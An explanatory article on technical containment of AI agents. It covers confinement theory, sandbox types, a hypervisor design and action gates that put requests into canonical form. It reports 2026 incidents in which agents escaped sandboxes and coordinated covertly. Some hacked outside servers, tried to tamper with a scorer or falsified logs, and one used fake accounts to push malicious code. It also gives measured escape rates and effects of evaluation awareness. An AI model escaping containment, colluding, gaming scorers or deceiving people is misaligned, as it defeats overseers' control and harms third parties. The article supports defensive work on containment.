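# Technical containment methods for limiting the behaviour of AI systems

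## What is containment, and what can it promise?

Containment means limiting an AI system's effects on the world by measures outside the model: the computer it runs on, the software that carries out its requests, and the checks that people and programs make on its work. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the word for the barriers that stop an AI from taking dangerous actions, and treats "AI boxing" and "AI confinement" as synonyms.

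The usual alternative to containment is training. Developers train a model to behave well, then rely on it to keep doing so in situations nobody has tested. Containment leaves the model unchanged and limits the effects its outputs can have. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when operators lose active control, whatever the cause. They want something similar for AI because training has known gaps. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), for example, deliberately planted hidden behaviours in models and found that the behaviours persisted through standard safety training. Developers can use both methods. A well-trained model produces fewer harmful outputs for containment to block, and containment limits the damage if the training fails.

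Monitoring is a borderline case of containment. A program that reads a model's output and raises an alarm is outside the model, but how well it works depends on the model's behaviour, such as whether the model writes down its real reasons. Moon and Varshney therefore group such monitoring with training. Under a definition based on where the measure sits, it is still containment.

For a long time, most of this was theoretical. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that versions of their models had broken out of test environments, reached the internet and hacked other companies' servers during internal tests of the models' cybersecurity skills.

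### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI model to handle its supplier invoices. The model reads emailed invoices, pays them through the bank's software interface and writes to suppliers when something is unclear. The mailbox and the bank interface are its tools, and a model that acts through software tools is called an agent.

The model only produces text. To pay a bill, it writes a structured request, known as a tool call, that names the tool and gives the account, amount and payment reference. Ordinary software then reads the request and moves the money. There is room for a check between the request and the payment, and much of containment happens at that point.

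The agent runs in a sandbox, which *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes as an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Here it might be a virtual machine with only the invoice folder and connections to the mail server and the bank. Every tool call must go through an action gate, a program that allows or refuses the call by fixed rules, called its policy. Security engineers call such a program a reference monitor. For payments, the policy might require that the account is on the approved supplier list, that the amount matches a purchase order and that nobody has paid the invoice already.

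Every guarantee depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the payment rules, it includes the gate's code, the supplier list, the operating system underneath and the employee who edits the list. Calling a component "trusted" means only that the guarantee fails if the component does, whether or not anyone had good reason to rely on it. A designer therefore wants to keep the trusted base small and, above all, to keep the AI model out of it.

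Four things could go wrong with this agent:

- It reaches something it has no business with, such as the payroll files or the open internet.
- It makes a wrong payment. A forged invoice sends money to a fraudster's account, say, or the same invoice arrives twice with its number written differently and the agent pays both.
- It leaks confidential information. A letter to one supplier gives away what another supplier charges, either openly or hidden in the wording.
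- It states something false, for example that a payment has gone out when it has not.

All of this can happen without malice from the model. The cause could be a mistake, an instruction that a fraudster planted in an email, or a goal the model picked up in training. An effective payment rule works in all of these cases, which is a large part of its appeal.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described the problem of leaks long before AI agents existed. In it, a customer gives private data to a service, which is a program owned by someone else. Access controls can stop the service from opening files the customer never shared, but they cannot stop it from passing the data it needed for the job to its owner. Lampson noted that a leak is in one respect worse than a wrong answer, because the customer has the wrong answer as evidence but will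 generally see no sign of a leak.

In the paper's best-known example, the service encodes information about the customer in the amount of the bill, because its owner must get a copy. Lampson estimated that the customer could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits by restricting the form of the bill. For example, a bill limited to 1,024 possible amounts carries at most ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Eliminating the leak is much harder. The service might also leave a file where its owner can find it, or vary the load it puts on the machine so that another program can observe the changes.

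Lampson sorted these leaks into storage channels, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. Later writers use "covert channel" more loosely. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026), which extends Lampson's problem from specified programs to learned agents, also treats information hidden in a bill as a covert channel, which is reasonable, since nobody meant the bill to carry the customer's secrets.

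The proposed remedy starts from a program without memory, one that keeps nothing from one call to the next. Lampson then gave four rules.

*Total isolation* forbids a confined program from calling any other program. This is enough to prevent leaks, but Lampson called it "quite impractical" because even reading a file or waiting for a turn on the processor involves the operating system.

*Transitivity* relaxes that by letting the confined program call other programs, provided each is either trusted or also confined. The operating system's supervisor, the part that runs everything else, has to be trusted because it cannot itself be confined.

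*Masking* deals with the channels that remain: the caller must be able to determine everything the program puts into them, the bill included.

*Enforcement* obliges the supervisor to hold the program to what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing it down or adding meaningless disk activity.

Purchase orders let customers set their own bills, an idea Lampson admitted sounds absurd. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out what is due, and the vendor can turn the order down. The same rule applies almost unchanged to the invoice agent. If the company's own software computes the amount and the payment reference from the purchase order, the agent writes nothing in those fields and can only decide whether and when to pay. The letters to suppliers are much harder to mask, because the agent's job is to compose them and nobody can compute the right wording in advance.

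Lampson acknowledged two weaknesses. There is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, so a designer can block the known ones and still miss some. Full enforcement may also take a lot of resources, in which case a customer might accept a limit on how much information the covert channels can carry. The rules have lasted anyway, and the 2024 survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* still lists them as the minimum requirements for confining an AI. The idea behind the rules has also lasted. It treats confinement as a constraint someone places on a program when it runs, rather than as a property of the program.

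### From confinement to AI boxing

Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could surround superhuman AI with rules or physical barriers and then examine its results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) answered that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He described a person locked in a house who can communicate only with captors who think a million times more slowly. With years to think, the prisoner would surely come up with advice that would free them once the captors followed it. This thought experiment assumes that the captors take open-ended advice, so it has much less force against a gate that accepts only a completed payment form.

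The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in 2010 that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains why it would be pointless: if all information about the real world is off limits, the machine cannot help with any real-world problem. A useful container therefore has openings, and the practical questions are about what may pass through them. In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Yampolskiy called Chalmers's problem the AI confinement problem and proposed a protocol for a more secure container, claiming only that it might delay harm. His essay for general readers, *The AI containment problem*, traces the problem back to Lampson and restates the four rules as "Laws of Confinement".

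One way to limit an AI's influence is to build an Oracle, an AI that does nothing in the world except answer questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an Oracle and found considerable difficulties. The main one, described in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), is that even a perfect box lets the answers through, and a clever enough Oracle might use them to persuade its keepers to give it more control. The same paper mentions informal role-plays between an Oracle and its supervisor, both played by people, in which the Oracle's player won surprisingly often. These role-plays are weak evidence about machines, but they suggest that it is unwise to rely on the operator to refuse. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* accepts that manipulation is a danger but still rates Oracles as strictly safer than AIs that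 are free to act.

Babcock and colleagues turned these ideas into an engineering programme in their 2017 guidelines. Their earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), had argued that careful teams would need containers to test a powerful AI before using it. For the guidelines, they reviewed the security record of common sandboxing products and found that, within the previous two years, critical vulnerabilities had been discovered in every major product they checked. They concluded that a container should combine several dissimilar barriers, so that a flaw in one does not defeat the whole container. They also graded containment by how much it burdens the user. Light containment uses convenient tools such as firewalls and virtual machines. Medium containment adds modest burdens, such as specialised hardware or an outside supervisor watching in real time. Heavy containment is the level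 one would want for a superintelligence, with strong theoretical reasons to think it cannot be circumvented, and it can mean restricting the system to a handful of yes-or-no answers.

Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a way to work safely on models until developers could make them share human values or accept correction, rather than as a long-term solution. They were thinking mainly of laboratories, where researchers can disconnect the internet. The invoice agent is in regular use and is useless without a connection to the bank, so its containment has to work with that connection open.

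### What a method limits, and how firmly

The agent's four possible failures call for different limits. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, an action gate limits what it can do, Lampson's rules limit the flow of information, and a requirement that every statement be traceable to evidence limits what it can claim. One kind of limit is a poor substitute for another. Even the best sandbox can't stop a payment to a fraudster, because the bank connection has to be inside it. A gate can check an account number against a list, but it has no comparable way to tell whether a letter is honest. For this reason, Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness from what their method can guarantee.

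Whatever a method limits, its promise can be weaker or stronger. Moon and Varshney distinguish three strengths of guarantee. Applied to a single rule, that the agent never pays an account missing from the supplier list, they look like this:

| Guarantee | What it rests on | What the company could say |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Tests on a finite number of cases | None of 3,000 trial invoices led to such a payment |
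| Distributional | Statistics, for cases drawn from a stated distribution | On invoices like those in the trial, the rate is very probably below 1 in 1,000 |
| Universal | A proof that covers every possible action | No request the agent can write will lead to such a payment |

The figure in the middle row comes from a calculation. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean results in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the trial is evidence against a rate that high. Even below that rate, a company that pays 50,000 invoices a year could make nearly 50 bad payments. The calculation also assumes that future invoices will resemble those in the trial, but a fraudster will try to send ones that don't.

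A universal guarantee does without that assumption. The person doing the proof treats the model as a source of arbitrary requests and shows that the gate handles every one of them correctly, so it makes no difference how clever the model is or who has been tampering with its email. Moon and Varshney order the three by the situations each one covers. With S standing for that set of situations,

S(empirical) ⊆ S(distributional) ⊆ S(universal).

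In their view, training provides a distributional guarantee at best. Ordinary sandboxing provides only an empirical one, because engineers test the underlying systems but do not prove them correct. They think only a formally verified layer of software around the model provides a universal guarantee.

The ordering is about coverage, though, and a guarantee can cover every case of a narrow property. A system proven to send money only to listed accounts could still pay a listed supplier ten times what the company owes. For some purposes, a well-tested limit on the amount would be more useful.

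Every promise in this field, including a "universal" one, holds only under certain assumptions. For the invoice agent, the promise is that no money goes to an account outside the supplier list, provided that every payment passes through the gate, the gate's code does what its policy requires, the list is correct, and the bank executes exactly the request it receives. If any of these assumptions fails, the promise no longer applies, and the proof provides no way to detect the failure.

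These assumptions need different checks. A proof can show that the gate's code is correct, but the supplier list needs an audit, because no proof about software can show that an account number belongs to the right firm. The assumption that every payment passes through the gate is a case of what security engineers call complete mediation, which means that no effect on the outside world can bypass the gate. Moon and Varshney call it effect exclusivity and state it openly as an assumption of their theorem. If the agent can reach a browser in which an employee is still logged in to the bank, the theorem still holds, but money can leave without passing through the gate. The sandbox has to keep that browser out of the agent's reach.

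## How well does a sandbox hold an AI agent?

Whether a sandbox can keep that browser out of reach depends on what the agent still shares with the outside. Every sandboxed program shares something, if only a processor or a power supply. Anything shared is part of the trusted base, because a flaw in it can let the program escape. The most important shared component is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices and handles requests from every program on the machine.

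| Form of isolation | What the agent has to itself | What it shares, and the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Its own memory | The kernel, and the rules for which requests it accepts |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and network | The kernel and the container software |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system on simulated hardware | The program doing the simulation, the host's kernel, the processor |
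| Purpose-built hypervisor | The same, with fewer simulated devices | The same kinds of component, but much less code |
| Separate hardware, no network | A whole computer | The people and storage media that carry data in and out |

### From process restrictions to separate hardware

The least resource-intensive method runs the agent's programs on the ordinary operating system and restricts the requests they can make to it. *Sandboxing 2*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, describes Janus, a tool that intercepts each request a program makes to the kernel and checks it against a policy, such as one that confines reading and writing to certain folders. The agent's programs still share a kernel with everything else on the machine. A 2013 talk at the Black Hat security conference warned that one type of Windows sandbox left almost every kernel flaw exploitable from inside. Permitting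 fewer requests reduces this exposure but breaks programs that need the blocked ones.

A container gives a group of programs its own view of the machine, so a program inside cannot see the files outside, but the programs still run on the host's kernel. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) cites surveys that list more than 200 weaknesses in container software, and notes that nobody had a systematic way to measure whether AI agents could find and use them. The paper introduces a benchmark for this, SandboxEscapeBench. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, each container in the test sits inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that breaks out of the container ends up in another sandbox. Google's gVisor is a compromise between a container and a virtual machine. It puts a second kernel, written with security in mind,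 between the container and the host's kernel.

A virtual machine has its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor simulates the hardware and keeps this guest system apart from the host. An agent that takes over the guest's kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and to escape it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in the host software that supports it. There is a lot of this software, because the simulated disk, display and network card all need code to handle data from the agent. Purpose-built hypervisors such as Amazon's Firecracker leave most of it out, but they still rely on the host's kernel and the processor.

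A separate computer without a network shares no running software with the outside, so containment depends on trusting the people who carry data in and out and anyone who can open the case. This is close to Lampson's total isolation and has the same drawback. The invoice agent could read a batch of invoices on such a machine but couldn't pay them.

This order reflects potential strength, but a carefully restricted process can be safer than a carelessly configured virtual machine. In the documentation for its coding agent, Anthropic rates the agent's process-level sandbox as good because the default settings are secure, calls containers "setup dependent", and gives virtual machines its highest rating only "with correct setup".

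### Network allowlists

Most useful agents need some network access. The usual compromise is an allowlist of addresses the agent may contact. A program outside the sandbox enforces the list by refusing all other connections. The invoice agent's list might contain only the mail server and the bank.

Even two permitted services can leave a large opening, because each is a large program that takes data from the agent and acts on it. A flaw in a service may let the agent take it over and use its connections, which are often much wider than the agent's own. Even a service without flaws may pass data on, as a mail server does when it delivers a message to any address. If a service stores data, another agent with access to it may be able to read that data. The boundary therefore includes the permitted services as well as the sandbox, and Lampson's transitivity rule applies to each service.

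Designers can at least keep valuable things outside the sandbox. Anthropic, describing its own products, writes that credentials that never enter the sandbox can't leak from it, whatever the cause (quoted in Willison, 2026). For instance, the invoice agent's sandbox doesn't need to contain the bank password if an outside program adds the password to each approved request.

An allowlist also does little to limit what an agent can learn from its surroundings. UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that researchers ran in a sandbox on the institute's research platform. Despite the researchers' initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there. This is not an escape, but such information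 would be useful to an agent trying to escape.

### Guillotine, a hypervisor for hostile models

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) assumes a finished and possibly malicious model that studies its own sandbox to find a way out, or tries to rewrite itself into something more capable.

Ordinary hypervisors are exposed to side-channel attacks because they take turns with their guests on the same processor cores. Both leave traces in a core's fast memory and in the circuits that predict which instruction comes next. A guest that can observe these traces can infer information about the hypervisor that it has no permission to read.

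Guillotine runs the model's code and the hypervisor on separate cores with separate memory, and no wiring leads from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. Control runs only from the hypervisor's cores to the model's. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and alter its contents, wipe the traces it has left, or cut its power. To guard against self-modification, it can also lock the model's memory so that the model cannot add new program code while it runs.

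A model core cannot contact any device directly, not even the graphics processors that do most of a model's arithmetic. It writes a request into shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor checks the request, carries it out if it is reasonable, and writes the result back to the shared memory. These channels, which Mickens and colleagues call ports, are in effect an action gate built into the machine, with a log of everything that passes. The hypervisor has few functions, so its code can be small, and the researchers want it formally verified.

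If the software and the chips both fail, there are physical measures. The design has six levels of isolation:

1. *Standard*: the model can use its ports under the normal restrictions.
2. *Probation*: the hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or logs more.
3. *Severed*: the model loses all its ports but stays powered, so that people can examine it.
4. *Offline*: switches cut the power and disconnect the cables, reversibly.
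5. *Decapitation*: the cables are damaged and someone must replace them.
6. *Immolation*: fire, flooding or other means destroy the hardware.

Seven administrators control the isolation level. Five must agree to relax it, but three are enough to tighten it. If a manipulative model persuades four of them, those four cannot relax the isolation, and the other three can still tighten it. If it persuades five, they can relax the isolation, and the remaining two cannot tighten it. The drawback is that any three administrators, whether mistaken or malicious, can shut the service down. The software hypervisor can tighten the level by itself but never relax it, and the system goes offline if the hypervisor loses contact with the administrators' console.

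Guillotine is a proposal, and it does not solve the hard problem of detecting bad behaviour. Its trusted base includes a detector that Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box. If the detector misses something, the stricter levels take effect only after a fault, a lost connection or a human vote. The design also needs special chips, and it protects the machine that runs the model. In most agent products today, the model runs on its developer's servers and the sandbox contains only the tools it operates. Separate cores in the server would not stop an agent from misusing a tool's permitted connection unless the hypervisor could recognise the request as harmful.

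### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known sandbox failure of 2026 happened through a permitted connection of this kind. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents could install software from an internal package store. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) writes that this store was the only route to the network that OpenAI allowed its agents in training and evaluation, and that by late May some of them had reached the open internet through previously unknown flaws in it.

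METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the week of 7 to 13 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had also used the store as a message board. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but the store was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, agents began an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and about 700 took part.

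Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were impossible by mistake. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they looked for a way to deceive or tamper with it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. METR concludes that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas Green writes in a shorter account that they were looking for the answers.

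METR's numbers are estimates. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing some of the communication. The agents under investigation had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. These problems cast little doubt on the main finding that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents worked together for days.

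The isolation was weak because the package store had exploitable flaws and did not separate its users. Poor operation made things worse. Green recounts that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting to a message board in late May and did nothing. The company reacted only in early July, when the agents' traffic crashed the store, and then rebuilt the machine without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. By 19 July the agents had administrator rights on one of OpenAI's research clusters.

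### Misconfiguration and deliberate access

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents spread over six runs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed. In all four, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to other organisations.

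The models did this without defeating any isolation. They were taking part in security exercises built by an outside partner and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A stronger hypervisor would not have helped, but a connection test before each run might have. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, and the search found no further case of similar severity. This is somewhat reassuring, although Claude belongs to the same family as the models under review.

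eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports what the company found in its own recent evaluations. No model had broken through the sandbox boundary to reach unauthorised outside resources, but models had exploited several misconfigurations, without compromising any external system. Outside partners must now verify the isolation before every evaluation and keep security tests offline by default.

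UK AISI had an incident in which nothing was misconfigured. It was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately switched on internet access, as was their practice at the time, so the sandbox let the model's traffic through. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests.

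In both the Anthropic and the UK AISI cases, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's released models have, which is normal in such tests. The one-in-five figure comes from an unusually capable model running without these safeguards on a task that called for hacking, so it would be a poor estimate for an agent doing routine work such as paying invoices.

### Trail of Bits tests a virtual machine

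None of these incidents shows how well a correctly configured virtual machine would contain an agent determined to escape. An engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits tested this in August with GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model built for security work. The engineer ran the agent in the sort of virtual machine they normally used as a sandbox, on an ordinary Linux computer, and told it to break out and read a file on the host.

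Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) counts three escapes by an AI agent from a virtual machine, although the first attempt crashed the host before the agent got out. The engineer had no doubt that a revised version would have worked. That attempt relied on a kernel flaw that had become public a few weeks earlier. The engineer then installed all available updates, but the agent got out through flaws that the developers of the affected software had already fixed, because the fixes had not reached the engineer's version of Linux. One of these flaws had never been labelled a security problem. Finally, the engineer rebuilt the virtual machine software from the newest source code and removed unneeded features. The agent worked for about twelve hours, abandoned several approaches and got out again by combining four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

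The same agent did not escape from Firecracker, though it crashed the machine. The engineer thought the agent might have got further with more time, but considered Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target".

Trail of Bits concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to contain a modern agent with hacking skills. The security expert Bruce Schneier relayed this conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) and commented, "It won't work". The evidence comes from one engineer's experience with one computer, on which some protections against processor flaws were switched off. Still, one escape is enough to refute the claim that such a machine will contain an agent, and the last escape did not depend on anyone having neglected updates. The comparison with Firecracker is weaker evidence, because one failed attempt does little to show that another would fail.

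The engineer recommends a minimal hypervisor, a Linux version with rapid updates, tight limits on network access and credentials, and active monitoring. Two further suggestions, limiting how long an agent can run and starting each agent in a fresh environment, would also have helped at OpenAI. An agent with twelve hours can try many approaches, and agents that find their predecessors' notes do not have to start again.

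### Siren measures whether agents leave

Trail of Bits told its agent to escape. Anthropic wanted to know what agents do when they could escape but haven't been told to. O'Rahilly and Kaviani built an evaluation called Siren to test this, and Anthropic now runs it on new Claude models before deployment.

*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the fullest figures on Anthropic's Siren honeypot system. Siren has 26 sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses, covering process restrictions, containers, gVisor and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. In each scenario, the model gets a routine maintenance task, and something that would help is outside the sandbox, such as a file, a set of credentials or a simulated internet service. The instructions may encourage searching or stress urgency, but they never ask the model to leave the sandbox or authorise it to use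 what is outside. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first so nothing reaches a real system. The models run without the protections of Anthropic's finished products.

Siren distinguishes three outcomes: reaching or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it without a reasonable claim to permission, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani call misaligned use. An agent that looks through a gap in the sandbox and then reports the gap has reached outside but has not misused anything.

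Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8 per cent of cases, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 per cent, and the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent. But these newer models still reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 per cent of cases. The improvement is therefore mostly in what they do after finding a gap, and a sandbox owner cannot rely on them not to look for one.

Anthropic tested three mitigations. One was to describe the sandbox and its limits in the model's standing instructions, and tell the model to stop and report when it lacks permission. This cut the rate of reaching outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent, and brought it to about 2 per cent or less for the newest models. A fall from 21 per cent to 2 is a cut of about 90 per cent, so the smaller reductions must have been in the older models.

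Another mitigation, auto mode, checks each action against the user's intentions before it runs. *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that auto mode blocked 96 to 100 per cent of misaligned uses when the testers replayed recorded runs. A replay cannot show what an agent would have tried after being blocked, so the figure may overstate auto mode's effectiveness. The third mitigation gives the model a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. With all three in place, misaligned use fell to 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5 and to zero for the five other models.

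Finding no cases in even 1,700 scenarios would not rule out a true rate of about 1 in 570, by the same calculation as for the trial invoices. Anthropic warns that the percentages are not probabilities for real use and that the mitigations do not replace correct configuration and patching. Only auto mode is containment in the strict sense, because the other two mitigations, standing instructions and a reporting tool, work only if the model follows the instructions and uses the tool.

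It is also unclear why the newer models do better. Anthropic thinks that training on boundaries probably helped but has not settled the question. The models may also recognise that they are being tested. XenoSpectrum reports that, after the UK AISI incident, Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed over which of these explained the newer models' better behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Those figures come from a different evaluation, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far the awareness changes behaviour. Without that estimate, it is unclear whether Siren's low rates of misuse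 would carry over to situations that a model believes are real.

### Can sandboxing be enough?

Green considers this question as an outsider to AI safety and describes his role as refereeing other people's arguments. The evidence he collects gives some support to both sides.

The case for sandboxing is that the failures were ordinary ones that engineers know how to avoid. One laboratory ignored a warning and left a known flaw unpatched. Another organisation connected its simulation to the internet by mistake, and a third opened its connection on purpose. The one minimal hypervisor in Trail of Bits' test held. Good isolation also works without any knowledge of the model's motives, which is especially useful when a model may behave differently under test. On this view, the events of 2026 discredit careless sandboxing, and the right response is smaller trusted bases, faster patching and, for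 the most important components, formal proof.

However, previously unknown flaws did play a part, both at OpenAI and in Trail of Bits' last trial, and regular patching doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported. Running many agents also makes an escape more likely. If 20,000 agents try independently, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. If the agents can communicate, one agent's success can help all the others. Problems of this kind kept occurring. Green reports that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used the internet's address-lookup service, which most networked programs need, to contact an outside chatbot.

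The two cases are partly about different agents. The optimists seem to be right about agents that can work offline. Running such an agent in a minimal hypervisor or on a separate computer, with people checking its output, removes most of the routes that agents used in 2026. Better isolation does much less for an agent that needs live services, such as the invoice agent with its bank connection. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, gives the example of an agent with access to a gym's booking system. Its permissions limited which service it could call but did not restrict whose reservation it could act on.

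## How does a standard form for actions make rules enforceable?

To control whose gym reservation an agent changes or whose account it pays, a company needs a rule about the action itself. The rule works only if the gate recognises the action, which an agent can write in many ways. For example, the invoice agent pays a bill twice when the company has already paid invoice INV-0042 and another copy arrives as "inv 42", because a program that compares the two numbers character by character finds no match.

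Coding agents have this problem on a larger scale. Many of their users keep a denylist, a list of commands the agent must never run. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, tested 1,709 such lists from public software projects and found that 69.0 to 98.6 per cent did not fully block the operations they were meant to block. Completing a list would take 217 more commands on average.

It is better to translate every request into a standard form and write the rules for that form only. Longer lists of spellings are a poor remedy because they may still miss the next one.

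### Canonical forms, and how they go wrong

Canonicalisation replaces every member of a group of equivalent expressions by one agreed representative, the canonical form. If x ~ y means that x and y are equivalent, a canonicalisation is a function c with these properties:

c(c(x)) = c(x)

c(x) = c(y) exactly when x ~ y

So an expression already in canonical form stays as it is, and a program can test whether two expressions are equivalent by comparing their canonical forms character by character. Also, c(x) is equivalent to x, because when c(x) replaces y in the lower line, the two sides are equal by the upper line.

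A gate can execute an action's canonical form in place of the original because the canonical form is itself an action. It cannot execute a fingerprint, which is enough only for comparing actions. *From Invariants to Canonization in Parallel*, by Köbler and Verbitsky, draws the same distinction for graphs, which are networks of points and lines. A complete invariant is a function that gives two graphs the same value exactly when they have the same structure. It is a canonical form only if that value is itself a graph with the same structure as the original.

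For invoice numbers, c might capitalise letters, delete spaces and hyphens, and drop leading zeros. "INV-0042" and "inv 42" then both become INV42. But some suppliers number their invoices by month, so 12-3 is the third invoice of December and 1-23 is the twenty-third of January. Both become 123, so c treats two different invoices as the same one. Keeping the hyphens would avoid this mistake, but c would then treat "INV-42" and "INV 42" as different invoices when they are the same.

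The harm from splitting or merging depends on the rule. Thaler (2013), in *Issues in Identifier Comparison for Security Purposes*, a document of the Internet Architecture Board, separates rules that grant permission on a match from rules that deny it on a match. The invoice agent has both:

| Rule | If c splits equivalent items | If c merges different items |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only accounts on the supplier list | The gate refuses a genuine supplier | The gate approves an account that is not on the list |
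| Refuse invoices already paid | The agent pays the same invoice twice | The gate refuses a new invoice |

Thaler notes that a wrongful permission is almost always far worse than a wrongful refusal. A cautious designer should therefore accept some splitting to avoid merging in the supplier list, but do the reverse in the record of paid invoices. The comparison rules for web addresses, for example, strictly avoid merging, which suits a list of permitted addresses but can make a list of forbidden ones unsafe.

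The company could use a different method to standardise each field. It could also rewrite the rule against double payment so that a match allows the payment. If each purchase order covers one invoice, the gate can keep a register of open orders, allow payment only against an order listed there, and close the order once it is paid. A misspelt order number would then match no open order, so the gate would refuse the payment.

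### The action gate step by step

Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes an action gate built around canonical forms. For each request, it works as follows:

1. *Parse.* The gate reads the request and extracts the parts that affect what will happen. It discards the agent's explanations.
2. *Canonicalise.* It fills in default values, replaces synonyms with words from a fixed vocabulary and puts the fields in a fixed order. The result states who is acting, on which system, with what operation, resource and parameters, in what context, and how far the effects could spread. The gate then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that for practical purposes belongs to this form alone.
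3. *Evaluate.* It applies the policy to the canonical form.
4. *Decide.* It permits the action, denies it, or defers it until something changes, such as a manager's approval.
5. *Execute.* If the answer is "permit", the tool carries out the form that the gate judged.

The evaluation is a function B(A, P, S), where A is the canonical action, P is the current version of the policy and S is the relevant state of the system, such as the money already spent this month. The same three inputs always give the same decision. Persuasive text from the agent can't change the decision because it is not an input. The policy version and the state have to be inputs because a €4,000 payment that is acceptable on Monday may be over budget by Friday. Faramesh also stores both in a tamper-evident record of each decision, so that an auditor can repeat the evaluation later.

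*AIRGuard* (2026) describes a similar translation of each action into a target, an expected effect and a type from a fixed list. The translation also includes the document or message that most directly led the agent to propose the action. Recording this source, which Faramesh's standard fields omit, is useful because a forged invoice can lead the agent to make a well-formed request.

In Faramesh, a manager's approval of a deferred payment does not trigger the payment. The approval changes the state S, and the gate evaluates the action again, so it can still refuse if the budget has run out in the meantime. However, approval may provide little protection. Chen and Lin cite a finding that users of coding agents approve 93 per cent of the commands they are asked about, so a policy that often defers actions may have much the same effect as permitting them.

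When the gate cannot reach a decision, because the policy is missing, a server is down or the request makes no sense, the action does not go ahead. The guarantee depends on this default refusal, because otherwise anyone who could crash or confuse the gate could get an action through. Refusing by default also avoids the weakness of denylists, which allow any action that nobody thought to list. The drawback is that the company cannot make payments while its gate is out of order.

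### The gap between checking and acting

The gate's decision applies to one form of the action at one moment. The decision is no longer reliable if the tool does something else or the situation changes before the tool acts.

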